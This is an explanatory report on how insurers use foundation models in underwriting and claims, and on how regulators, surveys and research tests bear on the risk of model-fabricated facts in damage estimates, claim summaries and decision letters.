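# Oversight of Foundation Models in Insurance Claims and Underwriting

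## How insurers decide, and where general-purpose models enter

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer a covered loss. In underwriting, it decides whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price. In claims handling, it decides whether the policy covers a reported loss and how much to pay. Insurers have used statistical models in both for decades. More recently, many have added foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and an insurer can adapt to many tasks, such as summarising a medical file, describing the damage in a photograph or drafting a letter. These models can make false statements about a customer in fluent, specific prose. Regulators in the United States and the European Union already require records, tests, explanations and human review from insurers, but it remains unclear which of these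 requirements would reveal such a false statement.

### From application to policy

An applicant first submits information about the risk. A driver might fill in a web form, while a business sends a building survey, several years of loss records and a spreadsheet of premises through its broker. The insurer then gathers its own data, which may include driving records, past claims, credit-based scores, medical records for life cover or an aerial photograph of a roof. An underwriter or a program uses this information to place the applicant in a risk class, a group with similar expected losses. The insurer calculates the price from the class and a set of rating factors. Unless it declines the application, the insurer then sets the terms, which include the deductible, limits and exclusions, and perhaps a condition that the owner replace the roof within six months.

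A model can take part in each of these steps, with very different amounts of power. US state insurance regulators, who write shared texts through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), are drafting questions for examining insurers' AI. The August 2026 draft, in the papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), offers useful terms for these differences. A system that "supports" a decision provides information without suggesting what to do. Systems that "augment" or "automate" decisions about consumers go further, and the draft treats both as having a direct impact on the consumer. For example, software that extracts the age of a roof from a survey supports the underwriter. It makes a recommendation if it also proposes declining the application, and it makes the decision if the refusal goes out without human review.

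Automated decisions are not new in underwriting. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, reviewed four NAIC surveys of insurers and found auto and life insurers using AI, or planning to, to automate both approvals and denials. Home insurers used it for renewals and for verifying application details. Language models mostly enter earlier, when insurers gather data. Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best told the NAIC working group that insurers usually use AI in underwriting to turn unstructured material into structured data. Every later step depends on the resulting data.

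### From loss to payment

A claim begins with the first notice of loss, when the customer reports what happened. The insurer opens a file, assigns an adjuster to investigate, and gathers evidence such as photographs, repair estimates, a police report, medical records and recorded calls. The adjuster checks whether the policy was in force, whether it covers this cause of loss and whether an exclusion applies. Someone puts a value on the damage or injury. At one or more points, a fraud screen scores the claim, and the insurer refers high-scoring claims to investigators. The insurer then pays the claim in full or in part, or denies it, and writes to the customer. It may later try to recover its money from whoever caused the loss, which is called subrogation.

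According to Cole and colleagues, nearly half of the auto insurers in the NAIC's survey already used AI to give adjusters information, its most common use in claims. Some also used it to set settlement amounts, assign claims to staff or evaluate images of the loss. In claims and fraud work, AI more often supported a person's decision than made the decision on its own.

Insurers seem much readier to let a model decide in the customer's favour than against it. Many use AI to identify claims with a low risk of fraud and fast-track them. Health insurers show a similar pattern in prior authorisation, the approval that a patient needs before some treatments. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) found that, of 76 companies selling individual major medical plans, 52 used, planned to use or were exploring AI to review requests for possible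 approval, and 9 to review them for possible denial. This difference is somewhat reassuring, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. But if an employee denies a request after reading a false machine-written summary, the denial is still classed as a human decision and would not be included in a count of automated denials.

### What goes into each kind of model, and what comes out

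A predictive model takes structured data, a row of numbers and categories, and returns a score or a class. The workhorse of insurance pricing is the generalized linear model (GLM), a form of regression. In its common multiplicative version the expected claims cost for an applicant is

exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ),

where the x's are the applicant's characteristics and the b's are weights that an actuary estimates from past claims. Because the terms sit inside an exponential, each characteristic multiplies the price. With a base premium of $600, a factor of 1.4 for a young driver and 1.2 for the district, the premium comes to $1,008. Fraud models have the same shape from outside: claim data go in and a probability comes out. Such a model can be badly wrong, but only in its number. It has no means of adding a new fact to the file.

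Software splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the program picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. When the model summarizes a medical file, the file's contents shift those probabilities, usually enough to make the summary right. But no step in the cycle checks the finished sentences against the file, and the same process produces unsupported sentences in the same tone as accurate ones.

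A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. An encoder converts each photograph into lists of numbers, which the model processes together with the words of the question to produce a text answer. Insurers' earlier image models typically chose from a fixed list (dent, scratch, broken lamp) and gave each option a score. A vision-language model can name any part of the car, including one the photograph doesn't show.

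Imsirovic made much the same distinction for the regulators. Predictive AI scores, ranks or flags, while generative AI creates new content and "can sound confident when it is wrong". A third kind, agentic AI, works through a series of steps using tools and can update a record or move a payment forward. One error can cause others before anyone steps in. He said insurers' agentic systems were mostly in early pilots as of August 2026.

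### Fabrication

In a hypothetical case, a woman claims for back pain after another car hits hers from behind. The insurer's language model condenses her sixty-page medical record to one page, which includes the line "Claimant reports a lumbar injury in 2019, treated with physiotherapy." The full record contains no such injury. The adjuster reads only the summary, attributes half of the pain to the supposed injury, and halves the offer. If the software also records "prior injury: yes" in a data field, the fraud model will treat that entry like any other data and may raise her fraud score because she never mentioned an earlier injury.

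The line about 2019 is a fabrication, meaning a specific statement that a model makes without any sign of doubt and that its inputs do not support. Most of the industry calls this hallucination, but uses that word more broadly. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which guides the EU's national insurance supervisors, describes hallucination as "inaccurate outputs" in its survey summary (EIOPA, 2026). Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, describe it as plausible but inaccurate or fabricated output. The narrower term is worth keeping because other model errors call for different checks.

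If a fraud model gives a claim a 5% probability of fraud and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, that is at most a wrong prediction, and it may not be an error at all, because one in twenty such claims should be fraudulent. Judging whether the scores are accurate requires the outcomes of thousands of claims. Detecting biased predictions also takes many cases, because scores that err more often or more harshly against one group may each look reasonable alone. Calculation errors are the easiest to find. If the repair lines add up to $4,180 but the estimate gives $4,810, anyone who repeats the sum will see the mistake.

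A reviewer can detect a fabrication from a single case, but only by checking the source, which here means opening the medical record to see whether it mentions 2019. High average accuracy offers little protection, since a tool that gets 99 statements in 100 right still puts the wrong one into somebody's file.

If the woman did hurt her back in 2019 but no document mentions it, the line is still a fabrication that happens to be true. If a doctor wrote the injury into the wrong patient's record and the model copied it faithfully, the statement is false but not fabricated. A summary that leaves out a real injury has a different defect, an omission. This can do as much harm, and a reader checking each sentence against the file would not notice it.

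### How common these uses are

US and European regulators have surveyed insurers, but they asked about different things. The US figures below come from Cole and colleagues and from Humphreys. The European figures come from EIOPA and from DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026).

| Survey | Insurers | What counted as AI | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US auto, 2021 | 193 | Machine learning, without GLMs | 88% using, planning or exploring |
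| US home, 2023 | 194 | Machine learning, without GLMs | 70% using, planning or exploring |
| US life, 2023 | 161 | Machine learning, with GLMs | 58% using, planning or exploring |
| US health, 2025 | 93 | Machine learning, with GLMs | 92% using, planning or exploring |
| EU, published 2026 | 347 | Generative AI only | 65% using, 23% more planning to within three years |

None of the four American percentages measures the use of foundation models. The definition in the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* includes chatbots, image recognition and ordinary regression, so a company with one pricing formula is counted the same way as a company with a claims chatbot. The auto survey dates from 2021, before the current language models existed. Carrier Management (2024) pointed out that the auto and home surveys also defined AI differently from the NAIC's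 later Model Bulletin on insurers' use of it. The draft examination questions of August 2026 would help because they ask each company to count its GLMs, generative or agentic models, and other models separately.

Some of the published figures also conflict. NAIC (2025) announced that 84% of health insurers "currently utilize" AI, while Cole and colleagues give 84% as the share using, planning or exploring it. Humphreys puts 86 of 93 companies (92%) in that wider group and lists the other 7 as having no plans, so 84% is probably the share currently using AI. For life insurers, Cole and colleagues list 121 using or considering AI in underwriting and 128 in marketing, but only 94 using or considering it at all, so the three counts cannot all cover the same companies.

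The totals are lower without plans and prototypes, though not always by much. In auto claims, 70% of insurers reported using AI, according to Mondaq (2022), compared with 80% in Cole and colleagues' figure, which includes planned and exploratory work. The drop is larger for subrogation in home insurance, where nearly 23% were using AI, almost 10% had a prototype and nearly 6% were still researching it. Among health insurers, Humphreys put AI in production at 70% for fraud detection, 62% for claims adjudication and 29% for prior authorisation, but did not make clear what the percentages are of. More recently, Recamara (2026), in *AI now mainstream at North American insurers*, reported a finding by the rating agency Moody's that two-thirds of insurers and brokers had AI in production in core operations. This figure also covers AI of every kind.

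EIOPA's survey is the one that covers generative AI separately, and its coverage of the market is good. iason's *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026) estimates that the companies that answered write about 80% of EU premiums. EIOPA described nearly two-thirds of them as "actively using" the technology but added that most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Active use must therefore include trials, so the share using generative AI on real claims or applications is smaller, though the headline figure does not show by how much. Of the 957 uses that insurers described, DLA Piper counted only 84 as agentic, most of them at an early stage. Tools that summarise customer calls and chatbots that give customers information about claims were already in production.

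About 64% of the uses were internal. EIOPA classifies these as back-end productivity, a harmless-sounding category that includes extracting data from medical reports and assisting underwriters. The invented injury of 2019 would have arisen in this kind of tool. Insurers appear to recognize the danger, since they named hallucination as the leading risk of generative AI, ahead of cybersecurity and data protection. As a precaution, some 38% used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model, and 21% trained a model further on their own data. Another 27% did neither and used the model unmodified.

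### Who regulates

In the United States, each state has a department that licenses insurers, reviews their rates and inspects their conduct. The chief regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose model laws take effect only in states that enact them. States have based statutes on the two model laws most relevant here. The Unfair Trade Practices Act forbids, among other things, unfair discrimination between similar customers, and the Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act forbids conduct such as refusing a claim without a reasonable investigation. Both apply whether a person or a machine wrote the text that led to a refusal. The NAIC's Model Bulletin of December 2023 explains how regulators expect insurers to meet such laws when they use AI, and a few states, including Colorado and California,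 have passed their own AI rules. Federal law covers particular matters, such as the privacy of health records and the use of consumer reports.

In the European Union, national supervisors enforce common legislation. The Solvency II directive governs insurers' capital and internal controls, the Insurance Distribution Directive governs how they sell, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers their reliance on technology suppliers. EIOPA coordinates the supervisors and issues guidance, including an Opinion of August 2025 on AI. The AI Act adds duties for all industries that depend on the risk class of each use. An insurer can therefore owe duties under both the AI Act and the older insurance rules for the same model, and GRIP reported that EIOPA has called for coherence between them.

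## Valuing damage from photographs

Most of the public evidence on photo-based valuation concerns cars. A car door has a part number, a list price and a standard repair time, so once software has identified the damage, it can look up nearly everything else an estimate needs. If the software misidentifies the damage, the same lookups produce an equally precise price.

### From photograph to payment

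The customer first photographs the car, usually in an app that asks for particular views, such as each side, close-ups of the damage and the number plate. Ageas UK collects its pictures through its own app, Photo Assist, according to Fortune (2021). Blur, glare or a steep angle can hide a scratch, and no picture of the bodywork will show a bent frame.

Software then identifies the visible parts and any damage to each. It needs both because the cost of fixing a dent depends on which part is dented. The next step is to decide whether to repair or replace each damaged part. A body shop can often work a shallow dent out of a steel door, but a cracked headlamp usually has to be replaced. If the repairs would cost nearly as much as the car is worth, the insurer treats it as a total loss and pays the car's value instead.

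The program then looks up the price of each new part and the standard hours for each operation, and applies a local labour rate. In simplified form,

estimate = Σ (part price + labour hours × hourly rate + paint and materials) + tax,

where the sum runs over the damaged parts. The insurer pays this amount less the deductible. Nothing in the formula reflects how sure the software was that a part was damaged, so a doubtful dent costs as much as a certain one.

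Finally, an adjuster approves the estimate, or the insurer releases it automatically under its rules. Repairers often find more damage once they take the car apart, and then ask the insurer for a further payment, called a supplement.

### Systems that insurers already use

CCC Intelligent Solutions, a US supplier of claims software, sells a product called Smart Estimate that fills in an estimate for a human estimator to review and edit, as Best Practice AI reports from the company's announcement. Another CCC product, Estimate-STP, can complete an estimate without a person. According to Celent's product profile *CCC*, this estimate lists parts, labour operations and hours, and taxes, and each insurer sets its own thresholds for which claims qualify.

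By January 2022, eight national insurers had adopted Estimate-STP, and CCC's deep learning tools had processed more than 9 million claims, according to CollisionWeek's *CCC Reports 8 Auto Insurers Using its AI-Powered Touchless Estimating Solution* (2022). Autobody News' *Indiana Farmers Insurance Now Using AI-Powered Estimating from CCC* later put the number of insurers at 15, including seven of the ten largest, and said they together accounted for half of US auto claims volume. Only some of these insurers' claims qualify for the software, so it values less than half of US auto claims.

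CCC's competitor Tractable had 20 of the world's 100 largest auto insurers as customers in June 2021, by its own count. Fortune named GEICO in the United States, Tokio Marine and Mitsui Sumitomo in Japan, and Covéa in France as customers. Ageas UK piloted the technology in 2016 and put it into wide use in 2019 and 2020. GEICO planned a slightly different use, in which the system, trained by Tractable on millions of past claims, would review estimates within seconds (CollisionWeek, *GEICO Partners with Tractable on Estimating AI*, 2021).

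These figures show adoption and come mostly from the vendors. Evidence on accuracy is thinner and older. According to *Wreck Recognition*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Tractable said its system estimated 25% of cases correctly without human help. In the same article, several body shop owners complained that automated estimates often missed hard-to-see damage, such as a misaligned frame, which led to poor repairs and haggling with insurers.

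Specialist systems usually attach scores to their findings, which insurers can use to send doubtful cases to an adjuster. In *Driving the Future of Auto Appraisal with Intelligent Automation*, Tractable promises a certainty score with every estimate, based on visibility, image quality and the severity of the damage. Some systems also show where the evidence is. PwC's *How AI helps insurance claims estimators boost efficiency* describes work for an unnamed client in which estimators could see on screen why the model made its prediction.

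A vision-language model can write the damage report directly from the photographs, without these steps. Its report is easier to read, but by default it has no score or marked region. Specialist systems are clearly in production, but there is no comparable public record of an insurer relying on a vision-language model to write the damage report for a car, although vendors don't always disclose what is inside their products. Most of the evidence on such reports therefore comes from researchers' tests.

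### Naming the damage

In a 2025 study, a general-purpose model identified common kinds of car damage about as well as a conventional neural network. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, used 1,500 photographs of damaged cars, keeping 300 for testing. Each photograph showed one of six types of damage: crack, scratch, flat tyre, dent, shattered glass or broken lamp. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 82.3% correctly without special training, and 88.0% after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples). A conventional network trained on the same kind of picture reached 83.7%.

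The fine-tuned model classified only 13 more photographs correctly than the conventional network. A bigger limitation for insurance is that every car in the test was damaged and the instructions required one of the six damage types as an answer, so the test can't show how often GPT-4o reports damage on an intact car. Hatzesberger and Nonneman also had the fine-tuned model locate the damage, but the dataset contained no correct locations to compare with, and they illustrated this ability with three pictures.

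*INS-MMBench* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025, covers a wider range of insurance, including auto, property, health and agricultural. Its 22 fundamental tasks, 12 "meta-tasks" and 5 scenario tasks progress from basic perception towards something like a real insurance case. This progression matters because a model might name every dented part and still mishandle the claim. The 11 models tested, among them GPT-4o and the open-source LLaVA, are now old, so the tasks are more useful today than the scores.

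A more recent test, *REALITYBENCH* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, October 2026), covered 26 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used computer-generated scenes of solar installation and vehicle repair, so the researchers knew what was in each one. On usable pictures of a dent, a scratch or rust, the models' average score for naming the kind of damage was 0.89 out of 1. Again, all of these pictures showed damage, so the test did not measure how often models report damage that isn't there.

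### Locating the damage

An estimate also depends on where the damage is, and the evidence on this is much less reassuring. Hogale, Pai and Ravi tested both naming and locating damage in *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (August 2026). They used CarDD, a public collection of more than 4,000 photographs in which people have outlined over 9,000 areas of damage. They first tried a small version of Qwen-VL, an open model from Alibaba, with 2 billion parameters and reduced numerical precision. It named the type of damage with 87.3% accuracy.

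The same model failed when Hogale and colleagues asked it to draw a box around the damage or give its coordinates. It reported damage in reflections, missed long thin scratches and gave inconsistent answers for almost identical crops of a picture. They do not report how often these failures occurred.

The remedy was to have a separate segmentation model locate the damage. Segmentation labels every pixel, here as "damage" or "background", and the damage pixels form a mask that software can lay over the photograph. The vision-language model then writes the report from the photograph, its mask and a short structured summary of the damage. This is grounding in a fairly literal sense, since a sentence about a scratch should correspond to a marked area of the photograph.

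To test whether such marking helps, they switched to a larger Qwen model with 9 billion parameters and had it write 100 reports in each of three conditions. They balanced the photographs across six types of damage. They counted a report as containing a hallucination if it asserted damage of a type or in a location that the human-checked outlines did not support.

| What the model received | Reports with unsupported damage |
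|---|---|
| The claimant's description only | 92% |
| The photograph only | 78% |
| The photograph with the damage marked, plus a summary | 31% |

The 92% is the least surprising figure, because the model had no photograph and filled in locations from the account of the accident. The same error could occur at any insurer whose software would write a report after an image failed to load. In the photograph-only condition, the model generally detected that the car was damaged but could not locate the damage. Many of those 78 reports may therefore have put real damage in the wrong place rather than invented a dent on an intact car. Misplaced damage can be just as bad for pricing, because the wrong place often means the wrong part.

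The 31% deserves the most attention. The regions in this test came from CarDD's human labels, even though the paper's abstract presents the result as the effect of automatic segmentation. The model was in effect looking at the answer key, and nearly a third of its reports still contained unsupported damage. With regions from the segmentation model the figure would probably be higher, since that model's marking was imprecise. A standard measure of marking is intersection over union,

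IoU = area in both regions ÷ area in either region.

If a scratch covers 100 pixels, the software marks 100, and the two areas share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or about 0.33. In Hogale and colleagues' system, only 4% of the small damaged areas reached an IoU above 0.5. They argue that the system usually finds the right region and outlines it badly, but their detection figures are hard to reconcile. In one table, a basic version finds two-thirds of small damage at a required overlap of 0.1, while the error analysis gives 35% at the easier threshold of 0.05.

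Thin marks are hard for specialist models in general. Hogale and colleagues cite an earlier segmentation model that scored 57.0% on CarDD overall, but 34.3% on scratches and 16.6% on cracks. Results also depend heavily on the training method. Focal loss, a common training objective, multiplies the penalty for each pixel by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label and γ is a setting. This concentrates training on uncertain pixels, including those in hairline scratches. When Hogale and colleagues trained with focal loss alone, the model learned to leave those pixels unmarked and found none of the small damage. An insurer buying such a system would probably not know which training objective the vendor used.

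The three percentages are rough for other reasons too. The 9-billion-parameter model also helped to score the reports, with a person settling doubtful cases. With only 100 reports, the 31% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. CarDD contains no claimants' texts, and the paper does not explain where the accident descriptions came from. Its appendix calls the text-only output "correct but generic", which is hard to reconcile with 92%. The gap between 78% and 31% is large enough that most of these weaknesses would not erase it. However, the exact rates should not be applied to an insurer's system, and the pipeline is a demonstration app.

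Both Qwen models are small, but evidence from roads suggests that frontier models still had the same problem in May 2026. *WildRoadBench* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models locate road damage in drone photographs. Closed frontier models did best but still scored less than half the available points, and every open model's score fell sharply on small targets. Newer generations were not consistently better. Aerial photographs of cracked asphalt differ from photographs of a scratched door, and newer models have appeared since, but the weakness is the same one that Hogale and colleagues found.

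### Size, cost and poor photographs

Perrault and colleagues' results show another gap, between naming damage and judging its extent. They asked the models to rate severity by area as minor (less than 100 square centimetres), moderate (up to 500) or severe (more than 500). The average score was 0.61, and the best model reached 0.75. The models had the thresholds, so most errors presumably came from misjudging size. Size affects repair hours and sometimes determines whether a part is repaired or replaced.

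To check the results from generated images, one of the researchers rated the severity of damage in 63 real photographs. Models that did well on the generated images tended to do well on the real ones, though the match was weaker for severity than for the other two questions the researchers checked. This supports the ranking of the models more than any particular score.

Models have improved faster at reading text. In *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly copied the details from 7 of 12 specimen driving licences. In the 2026 test, models read most labels and plates almost perfectly. The 17-character vehicle identification number remained difficult, with an average score of 0.59, although Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 0.89. An error in this number could lead the software to look up parts for a different version of the car.

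Perrault and colleagues point out that earlier insurance tests, including INS-MMBench, assumed adequate photographs. In their own test, the models' answers scored 0.71 on adequate pictures and 0.50 on the rest across all tasks. Most of the 26 models scored lower at judging whether damage photographs were adequate than a program that accepted every picture would have. GPT-6 Astra erred on the cautious side, accepting only 15% of the inadequate damage pictures but rejecting most of the adequate ones. Some of these errors may reflect vague instructions such as "about an arm's length", on which the human raters also disagreed.

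None of these results measures how accurately a model estimates repair costs. Hatzesberger and Nonneman suggest that language models can offer preliminary cost estimates, but they did not test this. Hogale and colleagues calculated costs with simple fixed rules, then graded 50 claim letters for general quality, with an average score of 3.8 out of 5. The most common fault was a vague repair cost. A proper test would compare a model's estimates with body shops' final bills and include undamaged cars.

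### A reflection in the estimate

In a hypothetical case, a driver scrapes the rear bumper of her silver car against a post and sends her insurer four photographs. In one of them, the reflection of a kerb curves across the left rear door. The insurer's vision-language model writes: "Shallow dent, about 12 cm across, lower left rear door. Repair and refinish." The pricing program looks up the hours and produces this estimate, before tax:

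| Operation | Labour at $60 an hour | Paint and materials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear bumper cover: repair and refinish | 4.5 hours, $270 | $100 | $370 |
| Left rear door: repair dent and refinish | 5 hours, $300 | $80 | $380 |
| **Estimate** | **9.5 hours, $570** | **$180** | **$750** |

Her deductible is $500, so the insurer pays $250. Without the door, the repair would have cost $370 and the insurer would have paid nothing.

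The adjuster sees four thumbnails, a short description and the table. The car has a left rear door, the hours match the database and the sums are right. A scrape to the rear bumper could easily have damaged the door next to it. An adjuster who checks only that the estimate is internally consistent, or that its prices are typical, will approve it.

Opening the door photograph at full size might reveal the error. A second photograph from another angle would be better, because a reflection shifts across the panel when the camera moves and a dent stays in place. The insurer could also give the model several slightly different crops of the photograph, since Hogale and colleagues' small model gave inconsistent answers to such crops, but agreement between them would prove little because a model can repeat the same misreading.

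A marked region would help the adjuster even if the segmentation model made the mistake. If that model labeled the reflection as a dent, it would outline the reflection, the report would describe a dent there, and the price would still be wrong. But the adjuster could check the outline instead of searching four photographs for whatever the sentence might refer to. A certainty score would help only if the reflection lowered it enough to trigger a review.

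If the driver takes the car to a body shop, a mechanic will probably notice that the door is fine. If she takes the money and lives with the scrape, nobody may inspect the door, and she has little reason to complain about receiving $250. Missed damage is much more likely to be discovered, because the customer or the repairer wants to be paid for it. An insurer that judges its software by complaints and supplements will therefore learn more about missed dents than about false ones. The error may cause trouble for the driver later, if someone dents that door and her insurer finds that it has already paid for the repair.

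## Reading claim files and drafting decisions

Many claims depend on facts recorded only in documents, such as the day a leak began or what a patient told a doctor. One claims executive told Carrier Management (2025) that the facts an insurer needs may be in a document of 50 or 60 pages, and that their company used AI to extract them, enter them in its system and guide its claims staff. The executive said the summaries were working very well, but that other insurers should test carefully because the results could easily be misleading.

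### From the file to the letter

Suppose a pipe joint fails under a kitchen sink. The homeowner's policy covers a sudden escape of water but excludes leaks that last 14 days or more. The owner has paid for an endorsement (an added clause) that removes this exclusion for hidden pipes. The file also contains a plumber's one-page report, which mentions corrosion on the joint, and a transcript of the call in which the owner reported finding water on the floor that morning. No document records how long the joint had been leaking.

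Software first converts any scanned pages to text and splits the file into documents, then into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. Most mistakes at this stage are mechanical. The conversion might turn "1-2 days" into "12 days", which the model would then copy. A split can also separate a list of exclusions from the line above it that limits them to commercial buildings, and the model may fill in the missing context with whatever is usual in such policies.

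Next, the software retrieves the passages that seem relevant to a question, such as whether the policy covers this leak. An embedding model converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and p, and the software compares them with

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖),

which is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The language model receives the highest-scoring passages, perhaps the top ten. The score reflects similarity of subject, and an endorsement that reads only "Exclusion 4(c) does not apply to concealed pipework" may come eleventh. The model would then answer from the exclusion alone, and nothing in its input would show that the owner had paid to remove it.

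The model also extracts facts into fields, such as the cause of the loss and how long the leak lasted. Because the plumber mentioned corrosion, it enters "leak duration: 21 days". The model invented this figure, but the database stores it the same way it stores the policy number.

The summary rewrites the field as "The plumber found that the joint had leaked for about three weeks." Even if the rest of the summary is accurate, it leaves out the owner's statement about finding water that morning, which is the one piece of evidence that might make an adjuster doubt the duration.

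The model compares the facts with the policy, finds that 21 days exceeds the 14-day limit, and cites Exclusion 4(c). It could add new errors at this step by misquoting the time limit or by attaching a real clause number to wording from another policy. Here it quotes the policy exactly and reasons correctly from the facts it has, but the duration is false and the endorsement is missing. The model proposes denying the claim and setting a reserve of zero. A reserve is the money an insurer sets aside for the expected cost of a claim, so the invented duration also affects the insurer's accounts.

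Finally, the model writes in the letter, "Your plumber's report confirms that the leak had continued for at least three weeks." The plumber did not write this, so the letter contains both an invented fact and a false citation. An adjuster who compares the letter with the summary and the fields will find no discrepancy, because all three contain the same error. The adjuster would find the error by reading the plumber's one-page report. The homeowner might also object if the letter gives the reason for the decision, which insurance law often requires.

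### What insurers have put into use

The German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils during power cuts. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven software agents share the work. One plans the steps and another oversees data security, while others check the policy, confirm that there was bad weather, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payment. An audit agent then summarises their decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. Allianz reports that the agents finish in under five minutes and that the time to settle a claim has fallen by 80%.

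These claims suit automation, since nearly all are for AUD 500 or less and weather records provide an independent check. But the employee starts from a software-written summary and could miss a false statement in it. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes some precautions. Potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, employees learn to challenge the AI's recommendations, and dashboards compare its outputs with the outcomes of claims. That comparison would miss any error that a handler accepted. Neither account gives an error rate or the share of recommendations that employees overrule.

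Allianz goes further with pet insurance in Germany, where it reports processing 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. Software extracts the text of documents such as invoices, and AI models check fields like the date and policy number against the policy data. If the system is uncertain, the claim goes to a person. This rule is sensible for blurred scans but protects less against fabrications, which come without any sign of doubt. Allianz (2026) counts more than 900 registered AI uses worldwide. It is also expanding its use of agents, and lists automation with them among the aims of its January 2026 partnership with the AI developer Anthropic.

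Swiss Re Corporate Solutions, which insures companies, deals with much larger files, since one loss can produce hundreds or thousands of documents. Its ClaimsGenAI tool, in use since mid-2024, sorts and scans them and looks for signs that a third party should bear the cost. Specialists examine each possible recovery and decide what to do. Swiss Re's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims* credits the tool with finding hundreds of chances to recover money beyond those staff had found, and with more than 1,000 alerts about irregularities in its first year. It does not give the number of false alerts.

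Zurich uses similar tools. Insurance Post reported that Zurich's UK business has been deploying generative AI to take in and classify claims documents. *Zurich pilots generative AI to spot claims trends*, also from Insurance Post, describes a pilot that searches the documents around a claim for patterns. Zurich's *How accurate data and AI can transform claims* also describes using AI to predict the likely outcomes of large commercial claims.

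### Errors in extracted facts

Insurers have published a lot about speed but very little about accuracy, so the error figures come from researchers. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for claims with substantial medical records, such as workers' compensation. The Casualty Actuarial Society funded the work. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

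The model first processes each document separately, extracting facts with a source, a rationale and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It then combines the results into variables that actuaries can use, such as injury severity, litigation risk and expected cost. The full design has 36 variables, and the test covered 14 of them. Where documents conflict, the program gives each finding a weight:

weight = authority of the document × confidence × recency × relevance to the variable.

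A medical provider's letter has an authority of 0.95 and a relevance to injury severity of 0.90. A phone transcript has an authority of 0.45 and a relevance of 0.38. Suppose the model misreads the letter with a confidence of 0.9 and reads the transcript correctly with a confidence of 0.75. If both documents are equally recent, the false finding from the letter has a weight of about 0.77 and the true finding from the transcript has a weight of about 0.13. The weights make sense as long as the model reads both documents correctly, but here they give the model's error the authority of the provider's letter.

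The test used 20 synthetic claims. A simulator generated the medical histories, and a language model turned them into clinical notes and wrote matching calls, letters and adjusters' notes. Two pharmacists scored the output for each claim from 1 to 5 on ten measures of quality. Their averages were 4.01 and 4.22, which don't measure the share of facts that were right. The standard deviations were 1.14 and 1.25. Scores that all lie between 3 and 5 can't vary that much, so each pharmacist must have given some scores of 1 or 2. The pharmacists differed by two points or more on 38 of 200 scores, and a third reviewer settled those cases. Lieberthal and colleagues attribute about 60% of the disagreements to borderline categories, such as moderate or major severity.

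The confidence scores looked useful. The model's answers matched the experts' more than 95% of the time when the score was above 0.85, and about 85% of the time when it was between 0.70 and 0.85. Lieberthal and colleagues suggest that insurers could process high-confidence cases without a person, but that seems premature on the evidence of 20 synthetic claims. Even with 95% agreement per variable, a claim with 14 variables would have about a 51% chance of at least one disagreement (1 − 0.95¹⁴), assuming errors are independent.

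They did not separate fabrications from other errors, though they list this among the controls a production system would need. They also warn that synthetic files are tidier than real ones and that language models handle machine-written text well. In a further demonstration on 420 synthetic claims, grouping claims by the extracted severity cut the error in estimated future costs from 6.5% to 4.0%. They did not test whether this gain was statistically significant, but the demonstration shows how one extracted word can affect an insurer's reserves.

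### Errors in proposed repairs

*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower task, using about 2 million real car warranty claims from PCMI, a software supplier to insurers and carmakers. In each claim, technicians had recorded the customer's complaint, the cause of the fault and the repair. The model received the complaint and the cause and had to propose the repair, which an adjuster could then approve. Since the repair is not in the input, a mistake is closer to a wrong prediction than to a misread file. But the model gives the repair as a plain instruction, such as "replace timing cover", with no probability attached.

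Mo and colleagues fine-tuned an open DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters on past claims. People scored how well its proposals for 200 claims matched the recorded repairs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.8 or more as correct. The model was correct on 81.5% of the claims, with a margin of error of about five points. Accuracy rose to 92.0% on a subset with clear, consistent notes, but insurers also have to handle unclear claims, so 81.5% is the more useful figure. An open Qwen model given only a prompt was correct in 62.1% of its usable answers.

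For tyres with sidewall damage, the general models proposed more repairs than technicians had made. A tyre with a punctured sidewall normally has to be replaced, and among 2,953 claims that mentioned sidewall damage, technicians had repaired the tyre in only 4. The fine-tuned model proposed 1 repair, the Qwen model proposed 65, and the original DeepSeek model, with a prompt, proposed 262. Many of the general models' answers followed the common advice that a puncture can often be patched, even though the input included the location of the damage.

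Mo and colleagues studied the remaining errors by having GPT-4o mini score 1,500 of the fine-tuned model's answers, then inspecting the 81 that scored below 0.8.

| Problem | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
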